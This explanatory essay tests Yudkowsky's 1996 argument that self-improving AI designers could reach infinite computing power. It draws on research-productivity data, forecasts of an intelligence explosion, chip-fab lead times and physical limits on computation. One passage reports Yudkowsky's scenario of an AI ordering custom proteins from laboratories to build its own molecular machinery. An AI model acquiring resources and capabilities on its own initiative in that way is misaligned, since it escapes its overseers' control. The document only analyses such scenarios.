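Here Y is output, each F is the amount of one factor, such as equipment, population or technology, and each exponent a is below 1. Suppose two factors have exponents of 0.6. Doubling either one alone raises the growth of output by about 52 percent, a diminishing return, but doubling both raises it by 130 percent, an increasing return. If both factors grow in proportion to output, the exponents add up to 1.2, and output reaches infinity in finite time. Hanson concluded that we should ask whether any newly growing factor changes overall returns from decreasing to increasing. In the doubling argument, the new factor is the speed of the designers.

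### The research behind Moore's law

The economists Bloom, Jones and two colleagues (2020) reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by first adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This "effective number of researchers" rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. For output, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout the period, as Moore's law states.

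Forty-three years contain 21.5 two-year doublings. If the research needed for each doubling rose by the same factor every time and reached 18 times its starting level, that factor was about 1.14, the 21.5th root of 18. With q = 1.14, the formula gives about 4.7 years, eight months more than Yudkowsky's four.

The 18-fold figure depends on which spending is included. Many of the firms also made products other than semiconductors, so in several alternative versions Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. The table shows four of their counts, converted.

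| Research counted | Rise from 1971 to 2014 | q | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share of research that patents link to semiconductors | 8-fold | 1.10 | 4.5 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 1.14 | 4.7 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and newer firms | 26-fold | 1.16 | 4.8 |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 1.31 | 5.8 |

The last row is a poor guide to the industry, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the research. Even using it would delay the predicted infinity by less than two years. For q to reach 2, research would have had to grow as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, which rose about three-million-fold in the same period.

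In the main estimate, the designers would notice the research getting harder. Their thirtieth doubling would take about 99 subjective years, rather than the two Yudkowsky assumed. But they would be running 537 million times as fast as at the start, so those 99 years would pass in about six seconds of real time.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the word "harder". The commentator pointed out that chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so a modern doubling adds vastly more transistors than an early one and unsurprisingly takes more people. The complaint about wording is fair, since the research needed to add a single transistor has fallen sharply. But it doesn't affect q, which compares one doubling with the next, however many transistors each adds.

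Chips are also unusual in how slowly their returns to research diminish. Bloom and colleagues estimated a number β for each field they studied, where each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the last. For chips β is 0.2, the lowest value among the fields where research clearly became less productive. For the American economy as a whole it is 3.4, so each doubling of productivity takes more than ten times as much research as the one before. Most of their figures for crops are higher still. If computers had been as hard to improve as maize, the research needed for each doubling would have grown faster than the designers' speed.

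### What the conversion assumes

Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, but the doubling argument depends on faster thought. If programs ran twice as fast only after every second doubling of transistor density, the first doubling of speed would take 4.3 years, and each later one would need 1.31 times the research effort of the one before. Computing power would then reach infinity after about twelve years.

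The historical figures also come from hiring more researchers, not faster ones. Some of the extra people duplicate each other's work, so the measured q is somewhat too high. As a check, Bloom and colleagues allowed for duplication by raising the research input to the power of three quarters. An 18-fold rise in people is then equivalent to a ninefold rise in speed, q falls to about 1.11, and infinity comes after 4.5 years.

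Kitchen's 1996 remark about design tools points the other way. Counting researchers leaves out how much more each of them could do in 2014 with a modern computer. Human designers worked at the same speed while their tools became faster, so a simulation that used to run overnight might finish during a coffee break. Machine designers that speed up along with their hardware don't get this benefit, because a simulation that takes an hour of their own time before an upgrade still takes an hour of it afterwards.

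Nobody has measured this effect, but the result depends only weakly on its size. If better computers made each researcher ten times as productive over the 43 years, q for machines would be 1.27, and computing power would reach infinity after 5.5 years. If the gain were a thousandfold, q would be 1.58 and reaching infinity would take 9.5 years. For q to reach 2, the gain would have to be about 165,000-fold.

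The weakest assumption is that q stays constant. Chip designers had a steady record over about 21 doublings, but computing power reaches infinity only if that record continues over infinitely many. If q instead starts at 1.14 and rises by 5 percent with each doubling, the intervals between doublings shrink at first, from two years to about three weeks. After thirteen doublings, 5.4 years from the start, q passes 2 and the intervals begin to lengthen. Machines are by then some 8,000 times as fast as at the start, but computing power never becomes infinite.

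### Chess ratings and fished-out ponds

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued against a singularity by looking at results rather than effort. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), the first of several posts on a Princeton technology policy blog, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal infinity, and that virtually nothing in the world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that the growth rate of the human population had itself risen over history, from about 0.001 percent a year to about 1 percent, though he agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever.

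Felten made a stronger argument, based on chess, in his second post. For more than thirty years, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, and so did the efficiency of their algorithms, but their playing strength, which Felten measured in Elo points, rose in a straight line. A player 100 Elo points ahead should win 64 percent of the time. Felten suggested that designing machines may be like chess, so that multiplying a machine's intelligence only adds a little to its skill as a designer. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than in a straight line, and each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last. In the terms used here, q would be just under 4. Felten found this very plausible but said nobody can know for sure.

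Part of the effect comes from the Elo scale. Each additional 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 at any skill level, so a straight line in Elo points means exponential growth in the odds. Chip progress would also form a straight line if it were measured in doublings.

Chess programs also gained strength by using their extra speed to search more deeply before each move. A program on a computer twice as fast could instead have played the same game in half the time, just as Yudkowsky's designers finish the same work sooner. The chess record is therefore evidence against the idea that more computing power makes minds much more intelligent, which the doubling argument doesn't assume. The chess record would apply to chip design only if each new generation of chips needed a better designer as well as more hours of design, and q would then be the wrong way to describe the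 difficulty.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are warier and swim deeper. He gave the example of drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Another example was Moore's law, for which he cited the 18-fold figure. He argued that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

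Ideas do get harder to find, but faster designers also do more research in the same time. Thorstad warned that even slowly diminishing returns have a very large effect when they compound over many rounds of self-improvement. The designers' speed compounds too. At the rate measured for chips, after thirty doublings the next one takes about 56 times as much research as the first, but the designers work a billion times as fast. Diminishing returns would stop progress from accelerating only if the research needed grew faster than the designers' speed, as past trends suggest it does for drugs and crops.

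Thorstad's argument is more effective against the claim he was mainly addressing, that machines will become many times more intelligent than people. A defender of the speed-only argument can accept all his evidence against that claim. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expected many readers to find implausible. He also cited a survey in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs.

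### Estimates for chips and software since 2025

Researchers who study AI now usually estimate an inverse measure, r, called the "returns to research". It is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The two measures are related by q = 2^(1/r), so an r above 1 means a q below 2. Bloom and colleagues' figures give an r of about 5 for chips.

Much of this work comes from the research organisation Forethought. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguished three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the chip-design loop, but most recent writers expect the software loop to start first because new software doesn't need a factory.

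For chip design, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, started with an r of about 5, based on how much computing a dollar buys. They cut it to 3 because they assumed that human thought makes up only 60 percent of the industry's research inputs, doubled it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and settled on about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. An r of 4 corresponds to a q of 1.19. Many experts think current chip technology is close to its limits. After allowing for this, the authors put the chance that chip design alone would sustain accelerating progress at roughly 65 percent.

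The answer is less clear for software. Davidson and colleagues collected the research group Epoch AI's estimates of how research effort had improved the efficiency of several kinds of program. The table converts these estimates on the assumption that a program that is twice as good does twice as much research.

| Kind of software | r | q | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
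| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.38 | 19 percent longer |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1.1 | 1.88 | 6 percent shorter |
| Training programs to recognise images | 1.4 | 1.64 | 18 percent shorter |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 1.22 | 39 percent shorter |

Chess again supports the sceptics, this time because of the effort needed to make the programs more efficient. The others support acceleration, though linear programming does so only narrowly.

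None of these programs is a modern AI system, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the image-recognition figure of 1.4 in five steps:

1. Doubling it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
2. Raising it to 4, to include improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.
3. Lowering it to 3, because the computing power for experiments would no longer grow.
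4. Lowering it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements on ever larger machines.
5. Lowering it to 1.2, because returns should worsen by 2030.

They gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure, which corresponds to a q from 5.7 down to 1.2. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Davidson and colleagues give that paper's range as 0.5 to 2. Both ranges include 1, so progress could speed up or slow down under either. The adjustments are also larger than the margin by which the final estimate exceeds 1. Without the first adjustment, the estimate would fall below 1 by the fourth step.

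An r above 1 also produces less acceleration in this model than in Yudkowsky's. Davidson and Houlden assumed that research needs computing power for experiments as well as thought, and that researchers working side by side partly duplicate each other's work. With their middle values, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 50 percent less in Yudkowsky's model. Software would still tend to infinity in finite time if r stayed above 1, they noted, so they made r fall to zero as software approaches a ceiling. They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that progress would at least begin to accelerate.

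Davidson and Houlden expect such a process to improve algorithms by several factors of ten. Their paper names Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as sceptics who doubt the improvement would exceed about tenfold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats returns high enough for hyperbolic growth in software as plausible and worth preparing for, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

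More recent figures are somewhat higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, relied on an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The corresponding values of q run from 1.78 down to 1.44. Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held up the work, fully automated research would be going ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Progress that now takes a year would then take five weeks. They stressed that the data are limited and the models simplified. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's 22 authors, so its agreement with Forethought is not independent support.

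Today's AI does only part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong the feedback already is. They measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports about their own work to estimate a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and they thought it was rising. A gain below 15 percent today is compatible with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen once AI does all the research.

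Part of the disagreement over r comes from basic measurements. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth for AI models range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.2 if effort grows with staff, at 2.5-fold a year, and 0.9 if it grows with chips. If efficiency grows tenfold and effort grows with staff, r is 2.5. The right measure of effort would weight people and computing by what companies spend on each, but the companies have not published how much computing they use to run AI models as researchers.

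## Does faster thinking shorten the calendar time?

Even if chips stay as easy to improve as the figures for research effort suggest, faster thinking would shorten only part of the time between doublings. Yudkowsky divided the full two years by the designers' speed, but those two years cover everything the industry does between one doubling and the next. Some of that, such as waiting for the concrete in a new factory to set, takes just as long however fast people think.

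### What a new generation of chips needs

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Engineers decide what the chip should do, turn that into a circuit, and test the circuit in simulation. The doubling argument fits this stage best because the work is mostly thinking and computing. A factory then builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. This takes hundreds of steps in sequence, in which machines deposit materials, print patterns with ultraviolet light, and etch away unneeded material. Machines already do almost all of this work, so human thinking takes up little of the time. The finished chips still have to pass tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

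Smaller transistors also require a new manufacturing process, which takes much longer. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the factories and bringing them to full output now takes five to seven years. He was describing a process called A14, which TSMC had already used to make test chips. The company planned early production for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

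Factories account for much of that time. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, quotes Wei as saying that a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, he said that construction of the company's second Arizona fab was complete, but that volume production would not begin there until the second half of 2027. Using an existing process at an established site can be quicker. Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that a fab announced in October 2026 should start production in the first half of 2028.

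The fabs need equipment, money and electricity as well. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a supply chain that grows only as fast as its slowest part. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and three companies make most of the specialised memory. TSMC alone budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion to invest in 2026. Each AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load and cannot run until a power station and a grid connection can supply it.

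None of these lead times is purely a fixed delay (the part of a doubling's calendar time that faster thinking cannot shorten). Engineers bringing a new fab to full output have to work out what causes defects, and faster engineers would do that sooner. A lead time also differs from a doubling time, because TSMC starts on one process before it has finished the last. A14's predecessor entered volume production in late 2025, so the two processes are only two to three years apart.

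TSMC expects circuits made with its A14 process to run 10 to 15 percent faster than their predecessors at the same power. At that rate, doubling a circuit's speed would take five to seven generations of processes. Designers get the rest of their gains from better layouts and from more transistors working in parallel. Parallel transistors speed up a mind only if its program can divide the work among them.

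### The arithmetic of a fixed delay

Suppose that three months of the first two-year doubling are a fixed delay and the other 21 months are thinking. Suppose also that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking. The first doubling takes 24 months, the second 13.5, the third 8.25 and the fourth about 5.6. The thinking soon takes almost no time, but the three months remain. The first N doublings together take

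N/4 + 3.5 × (1 − 1/2^N) years

which is about 6 years for ten doublings and 8.5 for twenty. The table gives the totals for other delays.

| Fixed delay in each doubling | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 | Years for 30 | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just under 4 | Just under 4 | Just under 4 | Infinite after 4 years |
| One day | 4.02 | 4.05 | 4.08 | One doubling a day |
| Three months | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11 | One doubling every three months |
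| One year | 12 | 22 | 32 | One doubling a year |

If each doubling includes a fixed delay, growth ends up exponential. With a three-month delay, speed eventually doubles every three months, or increases sixteenfold each year. Doublings then come eight times as often as before, and even instantaneous thinking could not make them more frequent.

Any minimum delay, however short, keeps the speed from becoming infinite in finite time. If every doubling takes at least some time d, then N doublings take at least N × d, and infinitely many would take forever. With a delay of one second, the machines would have doubled their speed about sixty times by one minute after the end of the fourth year, reaching roughly a billion billion times human speed, and would go on doubling it every second. That growth would still alarm anyone worried about runaway growth, but the speed would be finite at every date.

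A fixed delay weakens Yudkowsky's most modest claim, that machines could soon do a million years of thinking, much less, because the machines keep thinking while they wait. After the tenth doubling they run about 1,000 times as fast as people, so a three-month wait gives them more than 250 subjective years. With that delay in every doubling, they would live through a million subjective years in about nine calendar years and a billion in eleven and a half. Without the delay, either would take just under four calendar years.

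### Shorter delays and work done in advance

Designers with 250 subjective years between chips would have good reason to try to shorten the delay. They might replace test wafers with accurate simulations, have robots build the fabs, or find a way to make chips without a fab. But computing power would again reach infinity in finite time only if the delays kept shrinking fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

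If the first delay is three months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, the delays add up to two and a half years. The thinking takes another three and a half years, so computing power becomes infinite after six years. If the delays instead fall to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their sum has no limit and computing power never becomes infinite, although the first thousand doublings would still take less than five and a half years. It also never becomes infinite if the delays shrink towards a minimum of an hour. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that every step of making a chip can become arbitrarily quick.

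Designers could also start the next design without waiting for the last chip to arrive. Suppose each chip arrives three years after they finish its design, and they move to faster hardware as it arrives. For the first three years, the new chips come from designs that people made at human speed, so speed rises at the old pace, by a factor of 2.8. After six years the designers are 18 times as fast as at the start, and after nine years about 24,000 times as fast. By the twelfth year, the multiple has hundreds of digits.

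Even this growth never reaches infinity, because the chips that arrive on any date depend on work done three years earlier, when the designers' speed was finite. But it is far faster than one doubling every three years, so a long lead time reliably slows growth only if designers need the results of one generation before they can plan the next. In 1998, Damien Sullivan doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors, which implies that designers do need those results. If simulations became good enough to replace them, a three-year lead time would hold growth back for less than a decade.

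### Why faster processors had not sped up progress

In September 1998, before he turned to Yudkowsky's version, Hanson examined Vinge's related remark that computers can run simulations faster than the brain, and that this speedup might make progress look almost vertical compared with the human era. Hanson took this to mean that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he gives two historical objections. Over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century before he wrote, progress had sped up enormously even though brains ran no faster. Over the last century, computer processors had become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much.

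Finney replied that many things influence progress, and that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to affect it. He suspected that simulations below some threshold are too primitive to matter. He added that if computing power kept growing and programs became as good as people at solving problems, computers would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson answered that if total computing power then kept growing at its existing rate, it would double perhaps every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

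As with Kitchen's point about design tools, the record cannot show whether faster thinking shortens the calendar time, because people were still directing the research at human speed. Hanson's objection is strong only against the view that faster computers will accelerate progress without replacing the researchers.

In a part of the exchange more relevant to fixed delays, Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and that "social shear" might develop between people who rush ahead and people who hold back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long limited economic growth. Yudkowsky's schedule has no such limit, since nobody in it has to finance a fab or decide to buy what it makes.

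### Using computers and running on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the doubling argument and added some of the missing conditions. He was answering a reader, Tim Tyler, who held, much as Kitchen had in 1996, that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. To test this claim, Yudkowsky asked how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He then asked how much progress would speed up if they received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how the machines worked.

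He guessed that little would change in either case, and that a doubling that normally takes eighteen months might take seventeen or nineteen. At the normal rate, computers become about 100 times as powerful in ten years, so his guess implies that a hundredfold change in the power of the engineers' computers would change their pace by about 6 percent. He reasoned that Intel spent far more on salaries and fabs than on computers for its engineers, so computing power was probably not what held them back. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel and could not really answer the question.

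One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and spend somewhat more on them. He conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be harder. The objection matters because such simulations are one way computers might shorten the waits for test wafers.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers run on the chips they make, this time along with the rest of humanity, who provide customers for the chips and investment for the fabs. He assumed that robots improve at the same rate and give the engineers fast hands and senses, that the technology meets no physical limit, and that the engineers' minds can use parallel hardware. In this scenario, the subjective time that researchers spend "thinking, and experimenting and building" drives progress. The resulting equation is the one Moravec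 had published in 1999, with subjective time in place of knowledge, so its solution also reaches infinity at a definite date.

In this scenario, receiving chips from six doublings ahead would make growth 64 times as fast in calendar time. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate this contrast with Intel. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and wrote that nobody can do infinite computation in finite time unless physics is quite different in character from what physicists now describe.

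The same model depends heavily on fast robots. Yudkowsky imagined that Moore's law stalls for ten years until researchers make a difficult breakthrough. For researchers running on chips at 256 times human speed, those ten subjective years take about two weeks of calendar time, but only if their hands and experiments speed up as much as their thoughts. If the breakthrough depends on a material that takes ten years to age, they must still wait ten years. Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem. He wrote that if hands and senses are the limiting resource, one should base the equation on progress in sensors and manipulators instead of computers. This change accounts for slow robots, but it doesn't account for chemical processes, such as ageing, that remain slow even when the robots are fast.

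Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that appear in even the simplest standard growth models. He also pointed out that factors can reinforce each other without producing accelerating growth, as in Kurzweil's first pair of equations.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats faster computers as one of several investments a machine intelligence can make in itself, along with more computing power and better algorithms. Growth then depends on how large the returns are and how soon they arrive. He illustrated the effect of delay with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared late, when products of earlier fissions broke down, and the number of neutrons doubled every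 two minutes. If none had been late and the multiplication had been the same, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

Yudkowsky warned that he did not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, but the distinction between quick and delayed returns explains why, as in 2001, he had the AI start with its own software and existing computers instead of new chips. In his fast scenario, the AI later orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machinery that can make faster processors. The hardware loop, which drove the whole process in the 1996 argument, therefore comes late in this scenario.

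A 72-hour delay in every doubling would matter very little. With the other assumptions as before, thirty doublings would take about four years and three months. But the 72 hours cover only the delivery of the proteins. Yudkowsky wrote "shortly afterward" and gave no lead time for the step from proteins to working molecular machinery, although this step would have to replace TSMC's five to seven years.

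### Experiments and computing power

Software research also has delays, because AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, and training takes computing power. If the supply of chips stays fixed, faster researchers may only lengthen the queue for them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing computing power, for example by choosing and designing experiments better, and research can grow without limit as thinking does. If σ is below 1, research eventually reaches a ceiling that more thinking can't raise. At σ = 0, research needs thinking and computing power in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

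A fixed delay has the same effect as a σ of one half. If each doubling takes d years of waiting plus some thinking time divided by the designers' speed, the pace of research follows exactly the formula that Whitfill and Wu use, with waiting in place of scarce computing power. In the three-month example, this limits research to eight times its old pace.

The estimate of σ uses figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by shifting strongly from people to computing, the two must be good substitutes, and σ is high. In the first model, σ was 2.58, so a shortage of computing would not stop an acceleration in software.

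Their second model measures experiments relative to the size of the companies' largest models. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need experiments near the frontier, and these became more expensive as models grew. This model's estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Software progress could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible.

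The same data thus support opposite conclusions. There are only 27 yearly observations of four companies, and many of the wages are estimated from sources such as job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure.

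Newer work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing power for experiments could hold back AI research, but its model covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human researchers' thinking. Cunningham and colleagues describe possible shortages of people for the tasks that AI agents cannot do, and of computing power for experiments, running the agents and training new models. Any of these shortages could weaken the feedback they measured, even if it is strong at first.

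This bottleneck is less of a problem for the 1996 argument than for one about software alone. Yudkowsky's designers get faster hardware with every doubling, so their purely computational experiments speed up as they do. They are limited instead by the physical work of making that hardware.

It is harder to tell how much AI already speeds up research inside AI companies than how much the researchers use it. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. Neither that estimate nor the engineers' reports that Cunningham and colleagues used shows how much sooner a research project finishes. An engineer whose code is ready in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run that tests it.

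### A doubling every nine months

One current trend superficially resembles the shortening intervals of the doubling argument. In October 2026, Juniewicz and You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles about every nine months, which is less than half of Yudkowsky's first interval.

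But this figure measures how much computing capacity the industry adds, not how fast any machine thinks. It rises when companies sell more chips and when each chip does more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that pace still held, the number of chips sold would have to grow by a similar factor to explain the total. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each thinks at the same speed as before. A single chip's performance also mostly reflects arithmetic done in parallel, and some of the gain came from using less precise numbers.

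Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that a faster-growing measure, the capacity to run AI agents, had risen 4.6-fold in a year. This measure is also a total for all agents.

The doubling time has also lengthened, while the doubling argument requires it to shorten. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold a year, doubling in under five months. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

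Rising spending accounts for much of the nine-month doubling time. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled only about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At that rate, spending on chips has to nearly double every year for the capacity sold to grow 2.5-fold annually. Buyers can keep that up for a while, as they did through 2026, but buying hardware faster doesn't make the people or machines that design it think faster.

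## Physical limits and what remains of the claim below them

Even if factories, money and customers never delayed the designers, physical limits would still make Yudkowsky's schedule impossible. The 31st doubling would take about 0.06 seconds of calendar time, and the 57th would take 0.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), in which light travels about 26 centimetres. Nobody could design, build and switch on a computer in that time, because a signal could not even cross a workbench.

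### Signals, heat and energy

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could run. He worked from the constants of physics, which apply to any computer, however well designed. He did not rely on Moore's law because he regarded it as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can exchange results. A signal takes at least d/c to cross a machine of width d, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Crossing a machine ten centimetres wide therefore takes at least a third of a nanosecond, which allows at most three billion successive crossings a second. How much this matters depends on the program. Neurons in a brain take about 200 steps a second. A program that worked like a brain and needed one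 message across the machine for each step could run up to 15 million times as fast, which is about 24 doublings of speed.

Halving the machine's width allows one more doubling, but the same heat must then escape through a quarter of the surface. Designers in separate machines would also have trouble working together. Light takes 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which is about 12 subjective days for minds running 15 million times as fast as people.

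A second limit concerns heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one watt allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second. Suppose that a program matches Moravec's estimate of the brain, 10^14 instructions a second, and that each instruction erases 100 bits. On 1,000 watts, it could run about 35 million times as fast as a brain, which is 25 doublings. Every further doubling would double the power it needs. After 47 more, it would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

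Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Lloyd recounts that von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release this much heat, but this was false. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which preserve enough information to work back to the input. Such steps need not release any heat. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information, so in practice every computer gives off heat.

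The third limit comes from quantum mechanics and applies to reversible computers too. To perform an operation, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a time of at least

h/4E

where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. Earlier results had used the spread in a system's energy instead of the average. They left open the possibility that a system with little energy but an enormous spread could change arbitrarily fast. The new proof ruled this out. A system can reach the limit when it flips back and forth between two states. Over a long sequence of different states, each step takes at least twice as long, so adding a joule of energy to a computer adds at most about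 3 × 10^33 operations a second.

A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules. Lloyd calculated that a computer using all of it at the faster, back-and-forth rate could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. At the rate for long sequences, it could perform half as many. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component runs proportionally slower.

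Lloyd called this machine the "ultimate laptop", but he did not expect anyone to build it. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into something like a plasma at a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would mean taking in and giving off about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. He estimated that ordinary matter storing one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

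Going from Moravec's 10^14 to Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 takes about 122 doublings. This count is somewhat too high, because one of Moravec's instructions requires many of Lloyd's elementary operations. If it required a thousand, there would be ten fewer doublings. Lloyd calculated that if Moore's law continued, which he thought highly unlikely, computers would take 250 years to go from the 10^10 operations a second of his day to his limit. Clark (2000) passed this estimate on to the Extropians list four days after the article appeared.

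The table shows where each limit would interrupt the 1996 schedule. The first two rows use the assumptions above about the machine and its program.

| Limit | Doublings after human equivalence | Time then left until the end of the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Signals crossing a ten-centimetre machine | 24 | 8 seconds |
| Heat from erasing bits, on 1,000 watts at room temperature | 25 | 4 seconds |
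| Energy, for a kilogram of ordinary matter | 86 | 2 × 10^−18 seconds |
| Energy, for a kilogram used up completely | 122 | 2 × 10^−29 seconds |

These limits therefore rule out infinite computing power, but they cut only the last eight seconds from the four-year schedule. Fixed delays in making the hardware would disrupt the schedule much earlier.

Using more matter would raise the energy limit without removing it. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations so far. A larger machine also has longer signal delays, so its extra capacity is of little use to a single chain of thought.

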